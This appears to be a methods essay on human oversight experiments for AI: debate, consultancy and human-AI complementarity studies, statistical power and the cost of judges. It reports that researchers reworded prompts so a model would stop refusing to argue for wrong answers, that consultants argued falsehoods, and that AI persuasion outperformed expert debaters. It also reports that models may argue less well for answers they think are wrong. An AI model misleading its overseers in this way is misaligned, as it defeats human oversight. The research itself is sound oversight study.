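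An extra group of ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the model's accuracy. This group was too small to establish that, and it was recruited separately, but the effect would be worth testing with a larger group because it would mean that AI advice makes the best human judges worse.

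### Fact-checking with a model's help

One response is to stop asking people to check everything. In 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind described two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In rater assistance, an AI helps the person who judges. In hybridization, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule determines whose judgment to use.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both by asking people whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Careful human raters, who were not necessarily specialists, had supplied the answer key. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the team used the share of verdicts that agreed as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote.

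On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI, the reverse of the deferring strategy, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This method requires the AI's confidence to be a good guide to where its errors are, but it doesn't require people to spot them. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the team chose the 62% cut-off using results on the same sentences.

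Jain's team then tested nine forms of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly improved average accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). It showed search results and quoted evidence but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing people two AI write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts had no measurable effect.

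In a larger follow-up, people with the evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the increase over the comparison figure of 89.3% may have come from practice, because that figure was from an earlier wave of the study. In a still later wave, experienced raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without help. By then the evidence no longer improved their judgments, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those judgments worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who studied fact-checking, likewise concluded that once an AI handles some cases alone, showing people its predictions on the others adds negligible benefit.

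*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, with 35,613 judgments from 416 people on eight sets of questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Committees of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On questions Sonnet got wrong, the unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time. This fell to 20.6% when Sonnet gave people up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In another method, Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about, and the committees' accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

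Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also agreed more often with the models' correct answers. It was 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. A study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. On unsafe agent plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% and 84.9% with it, so the help would have let more dangerous plans through. Shi's team caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the fall.

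They also tried to repeat the success of hybridization. A perfect rule for choosing between unaided people and Sonnet would have scored 78.0%. The team tested rules in 260 set-ups, which differed in the questions, the measure of the model's confidence and the pairing of human and AI answers. Even the best rule in each set-up scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using the better source. A model's confidence was a good enough guide for Gemini's factual sentences, but usually not for this wider range of tasks.

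### When the model outperforms the experts

Sandwiching needs a model that is better than the non-experts and worse than the experts. In 2022, Bowman's model scored 57% on MMLU, far below the estimated 90% for experts. By 2026, researchers had to search for suitable tasks. Shi's team reviewed more than forty collections of questions, looking for those on which a model scored below 70%, and often rejected collections because models already scored close to the maximum. The questions left after such a search are unusually hard for models, which partly explains why people and models scored nearly the same in that study.

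Experts' answers are no longer a reliable standard once the model is better than the available experts. Suppose experts answer two-option questions with 90% accuracy and researchers use their answers as the key. If a team of non-experts working with a model is always right, it will score 90%, because its answers differ from the key wherever the experts erred. A team that is right 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to the experts', will score about 88%. A team that is right only 90% of the time but repeats every one of the experts' mistakes will score 100%. Teams would then score higher for agreeing with the experts than for being right, and the researchers could not tell this from the scores.

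Researchers can postpone this by giving the experts more time or having them work in groups. They can also let the experts consult a model, but then the standard depends on the kind of system under test. Or they can keep using an older, weaker model and assume that a method that works on it will work on a stronger one. The deferring strategy gives reason to doubt that assumption, since its benefit disappears as the model improves. *Confirmation bias* also cites a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that when an AI was better than the people working with it, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

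A third possibility is to use questions whose answers can be checked without an expert. In their first experiment, Recchia's team used a computer program to confirm which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical. This kind of check stays reliable as models improve. But tasks that can be checked automatically need human oversight least, because developers can use the check to train a model directly.

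Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI judges become better overall, partly because people are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions about human preferences. A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues disputed this, writing that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their earlier answer when asked about it. An experimenter who used human preferences as the standard would still have to decide which of a person's answers to count as correct.

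## Where the time goes in a human study

Judging a debate is quick. Liu and colleagues expected each participant in their detective study to need 15 minutes, or about 100 hours in total for all 400. The participants didn't have to wait for each other, so in principle they could all have finished in a day. Studies take months because researchers first have to produce something worth judging, and some designs need particular people to be available at the same time.

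### Preparing the debates

A human study starts with its questions, since every later stage depends on them. Carro and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. For each topic, they took true statements from specialist sources, such as NASA's material on black holes, and wrote a false counterpart to each, of about the same length and detail. They needed answers that anyone could check, which ruled out most political topics, and laypeople had to know enough to make a guess.

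No domain expert verified the statements, which saved time but probably made the true/false labels somewhat less accurate. One statement labeled false is that in the 1970s the United States publicly funded research on supersonic airliners, then decided they weren't viable. This is close to the truth, since Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and a judge who knows that could be marked wrong for calling the statement true.

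Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend a slower procedure for collecting human ratings of machine-written summaries. Experts first refine the rating criteria until their own ratings agree well enough. A small group of non-experts then rates a sample, and researchers recruit the remaining raters only when this group agrees with the experts. The first step alone could take a while, since researchers in two summarisation projects they cite agreed with each other in only 60% and 73% of cases.

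Researchers then produce the debates, which they can do entirely in advance if judges only read them. Liu's team had a language model grade each debate against a rubric adapted from competitive debating, and regenerated the ones that failed until they passed. Getting a model to argue well for a wrong answer can be much harder, and this difficulty ended the NYU project described below.

The interface can be simple if judges only read. Carro's team used LimeSurvey, an existing online survey tool. Live conversation takes more engineering. For the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues built a web application that paired each arriving participant with a person or an AI, enforced turn-taking, and disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-written text.

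Researchers can build the interface while they wait for ethics approval, but nobody can take part in the study until the approval arrives. Hackenburg's team needed approval from a committee at Oxford and a board at AISI. Methods sections usually name the committee but leave out how long approval took. Researchers also have to preregister the study, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analysis, before they collect data.

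### From recruitment to analysis

Finding people with a rare skill takes longer than recruiting anonymous judges online. Before their first study, Hackenburg's team spent three weeks running an online tournament in which 1,154 people competed to be the most persuasive, then invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited competitive debaters, who had 21 days' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.

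Training can only start once the questions and interface are ready. Liu's participants did one practice round with immediate feedback. Hagendorff and Fabi propose having raters practice until they have rated at least ten summaries adequately, then slipping in further summaries with known ratings to catch anyone whose standards drift.

A pilot should show whether the task is too easy or too hard, but small pilots can mislead. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether language models help novices do the kind of work needed to make a virus. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of participants to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models as well, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. On the second day, they had to add an easier pass mark for the first task, measuring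 small volumes of liquid, because so few people were passing. With so few completions, the trial was too small to answer its main question.

The main run is slow when people have to be online together. Hackenburg's human persuaders had to be available when participants arrived, so the team opened the experiment for a set four-hour window each day. A typical conversation lasted 10 to 14 minutes, but the four studies ran for just under seven months, from 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026. Michael and colleagues also needed about seven months.

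Final exclusions and analysis have to wait until the last participant finishes. Some exclusion rules are easy to apply. Liu's team, for example, excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. In Hong's trial, a three-member committee decided which participants had attended enough sessions, without knowing which of them had used language models. Hong's team also registered its analysis plan before anyone matched results to groups. Such precautions take time, but they stop researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want.

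### The NYU code debates

One project at NYU's Alignment Research Group never got past the pilot stage. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the team wanted to test debate with judges who lacked a whole skill, whereas judges in earlier experiments had only lacked access to a story. The team asked people who couldn't program to answer questions about code. If these judges could answer correctly, experts might be able to supervise an AI that understands things no human does.

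Each question showed a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4. Models argued in both the debates and the consultancies, and judges could question them and search the web. The five judges had already worked on the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, so they needed little training. In each of two pilots, each person judged two debates and two consultancies, which gave ten judgments per protocol.

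The first pilot used easy questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and consultant. One question was about a function that counted the sentences beginning with "I" in a text, and the input was "Hello world". The consultant, which had been assigned the wrong answer of 1, claimed that the text met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic", and the judge didn't believe it. In one debate, the model defending a wrong answer admitted that the answer was implausible. Another judge found the answer by working through the computation, so there was hardly any capability gap between judge and model on that question.

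Judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of the ten debates. Both mistakes were on the same question, about a function that resembles a standard program for converting a number to another base. The number 8 in base 3 is 22, which was one of the options, but the code as printed in the postmortem returns 222. A debater could easily have made the wrong answer sound right, perhaps without meaning to.

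Because the consultancies had been so easy to judge, the team switched to much harder questions and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It refused to help if anything in the prompt suggested misleading the judge, so the team removed every such instruction. On the easy questions, it still often refused or switched sides and argued for the correct answer. It did this less on the harder questions, but the model defending the correct answer also made more mistakes on those.

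The team also gave the models a record of what the code did at each step, and altered it to fit the wrong answer for whichever model had to defend that answer. This helped only slightly. One consultant stated that 14 is less than 5 and wouldn't explain why. Judges were right in nine of ten consultancies and, as before, in eight of ten debates. The team then dropped the project in that form, mainly because the models could not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions and made too many mistakes on hard ones.

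### Why the result did not count against debate

Judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates, but this may reflect a problem with the experiment rather than a weakness of debate. The team had included consultancy partly to check whether the experiment worked. Consultancy was supposed to imitate an AI that can exploit a judge's ignorance, which it can do only if consultants defending wrong answers win fairly often.

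The postmortem's averages show how rarely this happened. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.625% when the consultant defended it, 87.5% when the consultant defended the wrong answer, and 70% overall. These numbers fit only if eight consultants defended correct answers and two defended wrong ones:

(8 × 65.625 + 2 × 87.5) / 10 = 70

Two judgments can average 87.5% only if both are at least 75%, so both of these judges must have favoured the correct answer. The one mistaken judge disbelieved a truthful consultant. The same calculation for the first pilot gives five consultants on each side, and every judge was right. Across both pilots, consultants defending wrong answers won none of their seven sessions, compared with 40% in the study by Michael and colleagues.

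The non-programmers didn't believe the lies, so an opponent had little to expose, as also happened with GPT-4 in Michael's study. Judges were already 95% accurate under consultancy, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit from debate even if debate works well. Five judges and eight questions were also far too few to show that debate does harm.

This reasoning is correct but easy to abuse, because researchers could call any disappointing experiment invalid. A good safeguard would be to decide before the main run how often a lying consultant must win for the comparison to count. The NYU team used the right check but gave no threshold.

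Better liars would not have solved every problem, because a skilled one could invent rules for Python that were false but consistent with each other. A judge who knew nothing about programming would have to look those rules up, but these judges averaged only about one or two searches per session. Some searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside its function.

### Whether models will now argue for wrong answers

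Even in 2023, not every team had a problem with refusals. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a project that began by checking whether Claude 2 would refuse to argue for wrong answers about a hidden story. The models argued well enough that the project went on to train them. The project was run inside Anthropic with specially fine-tuned versions of the model, while the NYU team used models as released. The NYU postmortem suggested trying a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training against lying, but its author didn't know how to get a good one.

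Models have since become much more persuasive. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of whom were world champions. In a later study, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

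Policy proposals have no correct answer, so this doesn't show that AI can persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths, though some of the results suggest it can. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). But nobody contradicted the AI, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

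The AI's advantage also depended on the length of its replies, which averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the team limited it to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Oversight experiments often set similar limits. Carro's team, for example, allowed 100 words per turn. Under such limits a model may only equal a champion debater, but it would still be far better than the NYU consultants.

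Recent studies have got models to defend wrong answers. Carro's team used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue both sides of 100 questions. They worried that debaters trained to be truthful would converge on the same position, so they required each one to keep its arguments consistent with a general true or false belief about the topic. Their human judges were right 51.25% of the time before a consultancy and 48.75% after it. Judges would score about the same whether they believed whichever consultant they got or ignored the consultant entirely. Liu's team got models to accuse innocent suspects but prohibited invented facts. The models only had to interpret real evidence misleadingly, which may be easier to elicit than an outright lie.

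Refusal therefore no longer seems to stop this kind of study, at least with questions like these. But models may still argue less well for answers they think are wrong, which is harder to notice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this difference even though its prompts told debaters to argue their side until the end. If models do hold back in this way, judges will seem better at resisting falsehood than they would be against a determined liar. Researchers still need to check how often the debater arguing for the wrong answer wins.

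### How results age

Hong's trial shows how much can change between an experiment and its publication. Its dates are unusually clear, though it was not an oversight study. The 153 participants worked from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. During the trial, participants in the language-model group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they had Opus 4.1 for only the final week. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems make fewer errors in this kind of work, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also include "Mid-2025" in the title, and more authors should date their results this way.

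Some findings should last longer than others. If people trust an argument more because it is full of jargon, a new model won't change that. A finding that models can't mislead non-programmers may be out of date within a year or two. It is harder to predict how long comparisons of debate with consultancy will hold, because a stronger model improves both the lie and the rebuttal, and nobody knows which improves faster.

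Repeating a human study with a newer model takes somewhat less work than the first run, because researchers can reuse the questions and the interface. They still have to generate and check new debates, find judges who haven't seen the answers, and collect the judgments. For Hong's trial, the sessions alone would take another eight weeks.

Studies with model judges are much faster to repeat. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate with language models in every role. In the discussion below the paper, they said they planned to test whether a critic from a different model family would find different errors "in the next few days". The original project had taken "the last few months", so model judges seem to save more time on a repeat than on a first study. Teams can also run more experiments with model judges. Carro's team ran five experiments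 with people and more than 40 with model judges, collecting 507 decisions from the people and over 75,000 from the models.

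## Sample size and statistical power

Carro and colleagues collected between 80 and 127 human decisions for each of five protocols. Samples of that size can reveal a very large effect. But debate has mostly changed people's accuracy by between zero and 15 percentage points, and a hundred judgments per protocol will usually be too few to detect an effect in that range.

### The basic calculation

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting an effect normally means getting a p-value below 5%. If the two protocols being compared were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time. Guidelines from the Wharton business school (2021) give 80% as a common benchmark for sufficient power. A study with 80% power has a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of the given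 size.

For comparing accuracy under two protocols, the standard formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of judgments needed per protocol and p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. For a 5% significance level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. If judges are right 60% of the time under one protocol and 70% under the other, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

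A slightly different version of the formula gives 356, so the study needs about 355 judgments per protocol, or 710 altogether. The size of the gap matters most, because the formula divides by its square:

| True accuracies | Judgments needed per protocol |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 60% and 75% | 150 |
| 60% and 70% | 355 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

With only 100 judgments per protocol, a study has 32% power to detect the ten-point gap, so about two out of three such studies would miss it. Michael's team ran 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. If the true accuracies are the 84% and 74% they observed, an experiment of that size has about 46% power even if every session is independent, so an exact repeat would be slightly more likely to miss the difference than to detect it.

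Carro's team calculated power in advance, but for a different comparison. They wanted to know whether the protocol's effect depended on the judge's starting belief, and assumed a conventionally "medium" effect (f = 0.25), which required at least 200 participants, or 40 per protocol. In a simple comparison of two equal groups with accuracy near 50%, f = 0.25 is a gap of 25 percentage points. With 40 judgments per protocol, the power to detect a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy is about 15%. The team collected at least twice as many judgments as planned, which raises that power to between 27% and 39%.

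### When each judge decides many cases

The formula assumes independent judgments, as if 355 different people each judged one debate. Researchers who have trained a judge naturally want more than one decision from her. But some people are better judges than others, so decisions by the same judge resemble each other and twenty of them carry less information than twenty decisions by twenty people. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

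design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per judge and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one judge's decisions are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than decisions by different people. If ρ is 1, each judge is either always right or always wrong, so her decisions after the first add no information. With 20 judgments per judge and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study then needs about 1,030 judgments per protocol, which requires 52 judges.

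The value of 0.1 for ρ is an assumption. It describes a group of judges whose true accuracies average 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points, so roughly two-thirds of them are between 50% and 80%. This spread seems plausible for unselected people, but oversight papers seldom report ρ for human judges. Carro and colleagues report a different quantity, the correlation between language models' verdicts on the same topic, which was at most 0.04.

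Recchia's experiment with freelancers allows a rough estimate of ρ. Ten freelancers researched the questions without seeing an AI's answer, and their scores averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 12 points. If each answered 48 questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the remaining variance implies a ρ of about 0.05. At that value, the study would need about 690 judgments per protocol from 35 judges. Ten people are far too few for a reliable estimate, so a team planning an experiment would do better to estimate ρ from its own pilot.

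Asking each judge for more decisions helps less and less. As m grows, the information from one judge approaches that of 1/ρ independent decisions, or ten if ρ is 0.1. A study would therefore need at least 36 judges per protocol, however many decisions each judge made.

Recruiting and training a judge also costs time, so the cheapest design is usually somewhere in between. *Power contours* (2019), on experiments in psychology and neuroscience, describes how to calculate the combination of participants and trials that reaches 80% power at the lowest total cost, but leaves the choice to researchers, whose constraints differ. With the design effect above, the best number of judgments per judge is

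m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

where a is the fixed cost of adding a judge and b is the cost of one judgment. If ρ is 0.1 and adding a judge costs as much as one judgment, three judgments each is best. If it costs as much as 40 judgments, as it might for someone with a rare skill, the best number is 19.

### When there are too few questions

In the main groups of Recchia's experiment, where people saw GPT-4's answers, scores varied no more than chance would produce, so ρ was close to zero. But the scores were similar because most people followed GPT-4, so they tended to be wrong on the same questions. Researchers would learn little about how people do on other questions by adding more people like them.

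The questions in an experiment are a sample too, just as the judges are. Debate probably helps a lot on some questions, when one quotation exposes the lie, and does nothing or even harm on others. Let τ be the standard deviation of this benefit across questions. If the same q questions appear under both protocols, the standard error of the average benefit cannot fall below

τ / √q

however many judges take part. Suppose debate raises accuracy by ten points on average and τ is 20 points, which is again an assumption. With four questions, the standard error is at least ten points, and power is at most 17% even with a million judges. With 16 questions the ceiling is 52%, and 80% is only possible with 32 or more. These ceilings are slightly too high for small q, because the 1.96 in the formula assumes a large sample.

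Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give power formulas for the main designs that combine a sample of participants with a sample of stimuli. In one of their examples, two conditions with separate stimuli differ by half a standard deviation, and the stimuli account for 30% of the variance. Their formula implies that power cannot exceed about 20% with 8 stimuli, or about 70% with 32, however many participants take part. They remark that many researchers assume enough participants will eventually guarantee adequate power.

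*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) reports simulations based on data from an online experiment. With 20 items, the power to detect one effect was below 60%, even with 96 participants. With 40 items, 55 to 60 participants were enough for 80% power. With 90 items, power was already above 80% with 45 participants.

A study with few questions can also produce false positives. If the analysis treats judges as a sample but the questions as the only ones of interest, it counts any peculiarity of those questions as an effect of the protocol. Adding judges makes this worse because the study measures the peculiarity more precisely. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false positive rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

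Liu and colleagues' speaking-order result has a p-value below .001, but it compares only two detective stories with two others, so differences between the stories could explain it. Their main result is safer because they manipulated both sides of every story. Still, their interval for the effect of manipulation, 2.9 to 14.2 points, doesn't account for the effect varying between stories. If the effect varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to roughly −3 to 20.

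Researchers can increase the number of questions without giving any judge more work. Judd and colleagues compare three designs in which 30 participants each give 15 responses. The experiment uses 15 stimuli if everyone responds to the same set, 45 if three groups of ten each get their own set, and 450 if every participant gets different stimuli. Using more questions used to take much more work in debate experiments, because people had to write or argue every debate. Models now produce the transcripts, so the main extra work is checking more answers. Carro's team covered 100 subjects with 200 debates, which is one of the best features of their design.

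### Debate against consultancy in Carro's experiment

Carro and colleagues write that debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy and that consultancy did not. Both statements are correct, but to establish that debate is better than consultancy, researchers have to test the difference between them. Suppose one protocol raises accuracy by 10 points and another by 8, each with a standard error of 5. The first gain is significant (p = .046) and the second isn't (p = .11), but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 7, which is not significant.

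The percentages in the appendix to the paper correspond to these counts:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.75% with consultancy. The gap is 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.0 to 23.8 (p ≈ .25), so debate could be much better than consultancy or slightly worse. If the true gap is 8.9 points, detecting it with 80% power would require about 495 judges per protocol.

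The team says in its methods section that it uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions in small samples, for differences between protocols. But the only such comparison the paper reports for individual human judges is between two forms of debate, one where the final question was about the subject of the debate and one where it was about a related subject. Accuracy differed by 0.8 points, and the team suggests on this basis that the benefit of debate carries over to related subjects. However, the interval runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, so judges could also have been 13 points less accurate on the related subject.

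Comparing gains instead of final accuracy makes debate look better because the debate group started lower, at 41.3% compared with 51.25% for consultancy. Judges gained 16.3 points with debate and lost 2.5 with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points (interval 1.6 to 36.0). Judges who only guess are right half the time on average, so a group that starts below 50% through bad luck will tend to improve without learning anything. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so chance would not be expected to raise its accuracy.

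A fairer analysis compares judges who gave the same answer at the start. It averages the gap among those who started right and the gap among those who started wrong, weighted by each group's share of all 172 judges. Debate's advantage is then 12.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 25.8. This is the best of the three estimates, because it uses the first answers without giving an advantage to the condition in which more judges started wrong. It favours debate but is inconclusive, since the interval includes zero. None of the three intervals is adjusted for the number of comparisons one could make with these data.

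Debate may be better than a single adviser mainly because it keeps people from being talked out of the right answer, although the paper's title emphasises that people correct their judgments. Of the judges who started right, only 11% abandoned the right answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Of those who started wrong, 35% switched to the right answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. This explanation would make sense, since half the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer and nobody rebutted them. But striking patterns are easy to find by going through a table after the fact, so this one needs to be tested in a new experiment.

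The two groups may also have differed in other ways. The paper describes random assignment to subjects within a topic, but not to protocols. The team adjusted pay as the work went on. Pay averaged £16.93 an hour for the debates and £11.48 for the consultancies, and better-paid judges may have read more carefully.

### Why small studies overstate effects

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. If two protocols have true accuracies of 60% and 70%, with 100 judgments each, the standard error of the gap is 6.7 points, so an observed gap must exceed about 13 points to be significant. Because the true gap is ten points, every significant result in favour of the better protocol overestimates it, and the average gap among these results is 17.5 points. With 355 judgments per protocol, that average falls to about 11 points.

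*Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) describes two such errors using terms from the statisticians Gelman and Carlin. A Type M error is an error in the magnitude of an effect, and a Type S error is an error in its sign. Sign errors are rare when the true effect is fairly large, but not when it is tiny. If debate improved accuracy from 60% to 62%, about 6% of studies with 100 judgments per protocol would find a significant difference, and one in five of those would show debate reducing accuracy. Simulated reading experiments in *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015) also produced significant effects in the wrong direction, but fewer as power increased.

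The advantage of debate found by Michael's team would probably shrink if someone repeated the experiment. With their sample, a gap had to be at least about ten points to be significant, and they found one of about ten points. If the true gap is five points, they had roughly a 15% chance of a significant result, and any such result would have overstated the gap by a factor of two or more. This overstatement comes from selecting results because they are significant, so it is worst in fields where null results stay unpublished. Parrish and colleagues published both of their null results, which deserve full weight in any estimate of how well debate works.

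### What better designs can repair

A study needs fewer judges if each one works under both protocols, because differences in the judges' general skill then cancel out of the comparison. In the earlier example, with 20 judgments per judge and ρ = 0.1, a study with separate groups needed 52 judges per protocol, or 104 in all. If each judge instead decides ten debates and ten consultancies, 32 judges are enough, provided that debate helps them all equally. If the benefit varies between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study needs 40.

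In a within-judge design, each judge must see different questions under the two protocols, so each question should appear as a debate for some judges and as a consultancy for others. Judd and colleagues point out that such designs raise problems of order and carryover, and that participants may guess the purpose of the study. A judge who has just watched an opponent expose a misleading quotation may start asking consultants tougher questions. She would then judge consultancies better, and the study would underestimate the benefit of debate. Randomising the order spreads this effect across both protocols but doesn't remove it. Within-judge designs also don't solve a shortage of questions.

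If researchers preregister their analysis, readers can be confident that they didn't choose the most favourable one after seeing the data. The choice affected the result in Carro's experiment, where three ways of comparing debate with consultancy gave estimates of 8.9, 12.2 and 18.8 points, and only the largest was significant. Preregistering the sample size matters too, because a team that tests its data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. But preregistration doesn't increase the statistical power of a study with 90 judges per protocol.

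Pooling increases the sample size. Liu's team combined four kinds of manipulation into one estimate, which used about four times as many judges as the separate estimates and so had half the standard error, about 2.9 points. But the combined estimate describes only the average of the four.

Laboratories could also pool their data. Four groups that each collected 90 independent judgments per protocol would together have the 355 needed to detect a ten-point gap, if they agreed on the protocols and on a baseline for debate. Existing experiments differ too much to be combined this way. Published successes also tend to overstate effects, and combining only those would preserve the bias, so groups would have to commit to sharing their data before knowing the results. They should also use different questions, because pooling experiments on the same four stories would add judges but no new stories.

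## Recruiting and paying expert judges

A study in which 104 judges each decide 20 half-hour cases takes 1,040 hours of judging. Researchers can buy those hours cheaply if any literate adult can serve as a judge. If the judges must be physicians or physicists, the hours cost several times as much, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

### Three jobs for experts

An oversight experiment can use experts to supply the correct answers, to judge, or to argue. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time the answers alone can take. It contains five collections of questions with worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and records where the flawed ones go wrong. For 319 medical exam questions, two clinicians each chose an answer and criticised GPT-4's answer, using the web if they wished. They reported a median of 29 minutes per question. If the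 mean was close to the median, the two sets of answers took about 308 hours in total.

In 97 of the 319 cases, neither clinician chose the official answer, and the team marked those questions as unreliable. The work took about 1.4 clinician-hours for each of the 222 usable questions that remained. An ordinary set of questions would lose fewer, because the team had deliberately picked ones that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between British and American medical practice.

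Experts who supply answers can also rely on a model's answer if they see it first. Partway through, the team told the clinicians that GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the questions. One clinician, who answered all 319, agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of questions before the warning and 58% after it, while agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence because the questions before and after the warning were different, but hiding the model's answer until the expert has given one adds no expense.

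For GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, Rein and colleagues (2023) had some experts write questions and others validate them. Recchia's team then gave the 198 questions in GPQA's high-quality "Diamond" subset to 20 new validators, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field. The new validators disagreed with the question writers on seven questions, and an original validator had already expressed doubt about several of them.

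The expertise a judge needs depends on the capability gap researchers want. Judges who represent the general public need no qualifications. But a chemist will probably supervise an AI that does chemistry. To imitate that, researchers need judges who can follow a technical argument but can't answer the question alone. Specialists from a neighbouring field are the obvious candidates. In the example, each would judge for ten hours, plus training.

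A human debater has to know the subject well enough to defend a false answer. The GPQA validators did this in writing. GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each question, and the validators tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. They changed 165 of the 198 drafts. The team also altered the answer options in 19 questions, most often because the validators couldn't build a good deceptive argument for any of the wrong answers.

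Live human debaters and consultants would add 1,560 hours of work, not counting preparation, if half of the 2,080 sessions were debates and half were consultancies. This is a strong reason to use models as debaters, although someone qualified still has to check what the models write.

### What ordinary judges cost

Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a task they expected to take 15 minutes, or $18 an hour. They accepted only fluent English speakers with a 100% approval rate on Prolific. Base pay for all 400 participants comes to $1,800. The team excluded 31 of them, so each of the 369 remaining judgments cost about $4.88 before bonuses and fees.

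Judges who accused the real culprit got another 50 cents. This is a weak incentive, because a judge who raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80% by reading carefully earns an extra 15 cents on average. A larger bonus might not help much. Hagendorff and Fabi cite evidence that higher pay doesn't necessarily improve motivation, and suggest telling raters how their work contributes to alignment research. In an experiment on debate, researchers would have to do this without revealing which protocol they hope will win.

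Recruitment becomes more selective when the judges need particular characteristics. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, needed people with known views on COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. The team used Prolific's filters to find US residents who spoke English and had stated a position on COVID-19 vaccines. Prolific had 39,736 eligible members, from whom the team collected 650 valid survey responses. The survey asked about background, politics and beliefs about the virus, vaccines and masks.

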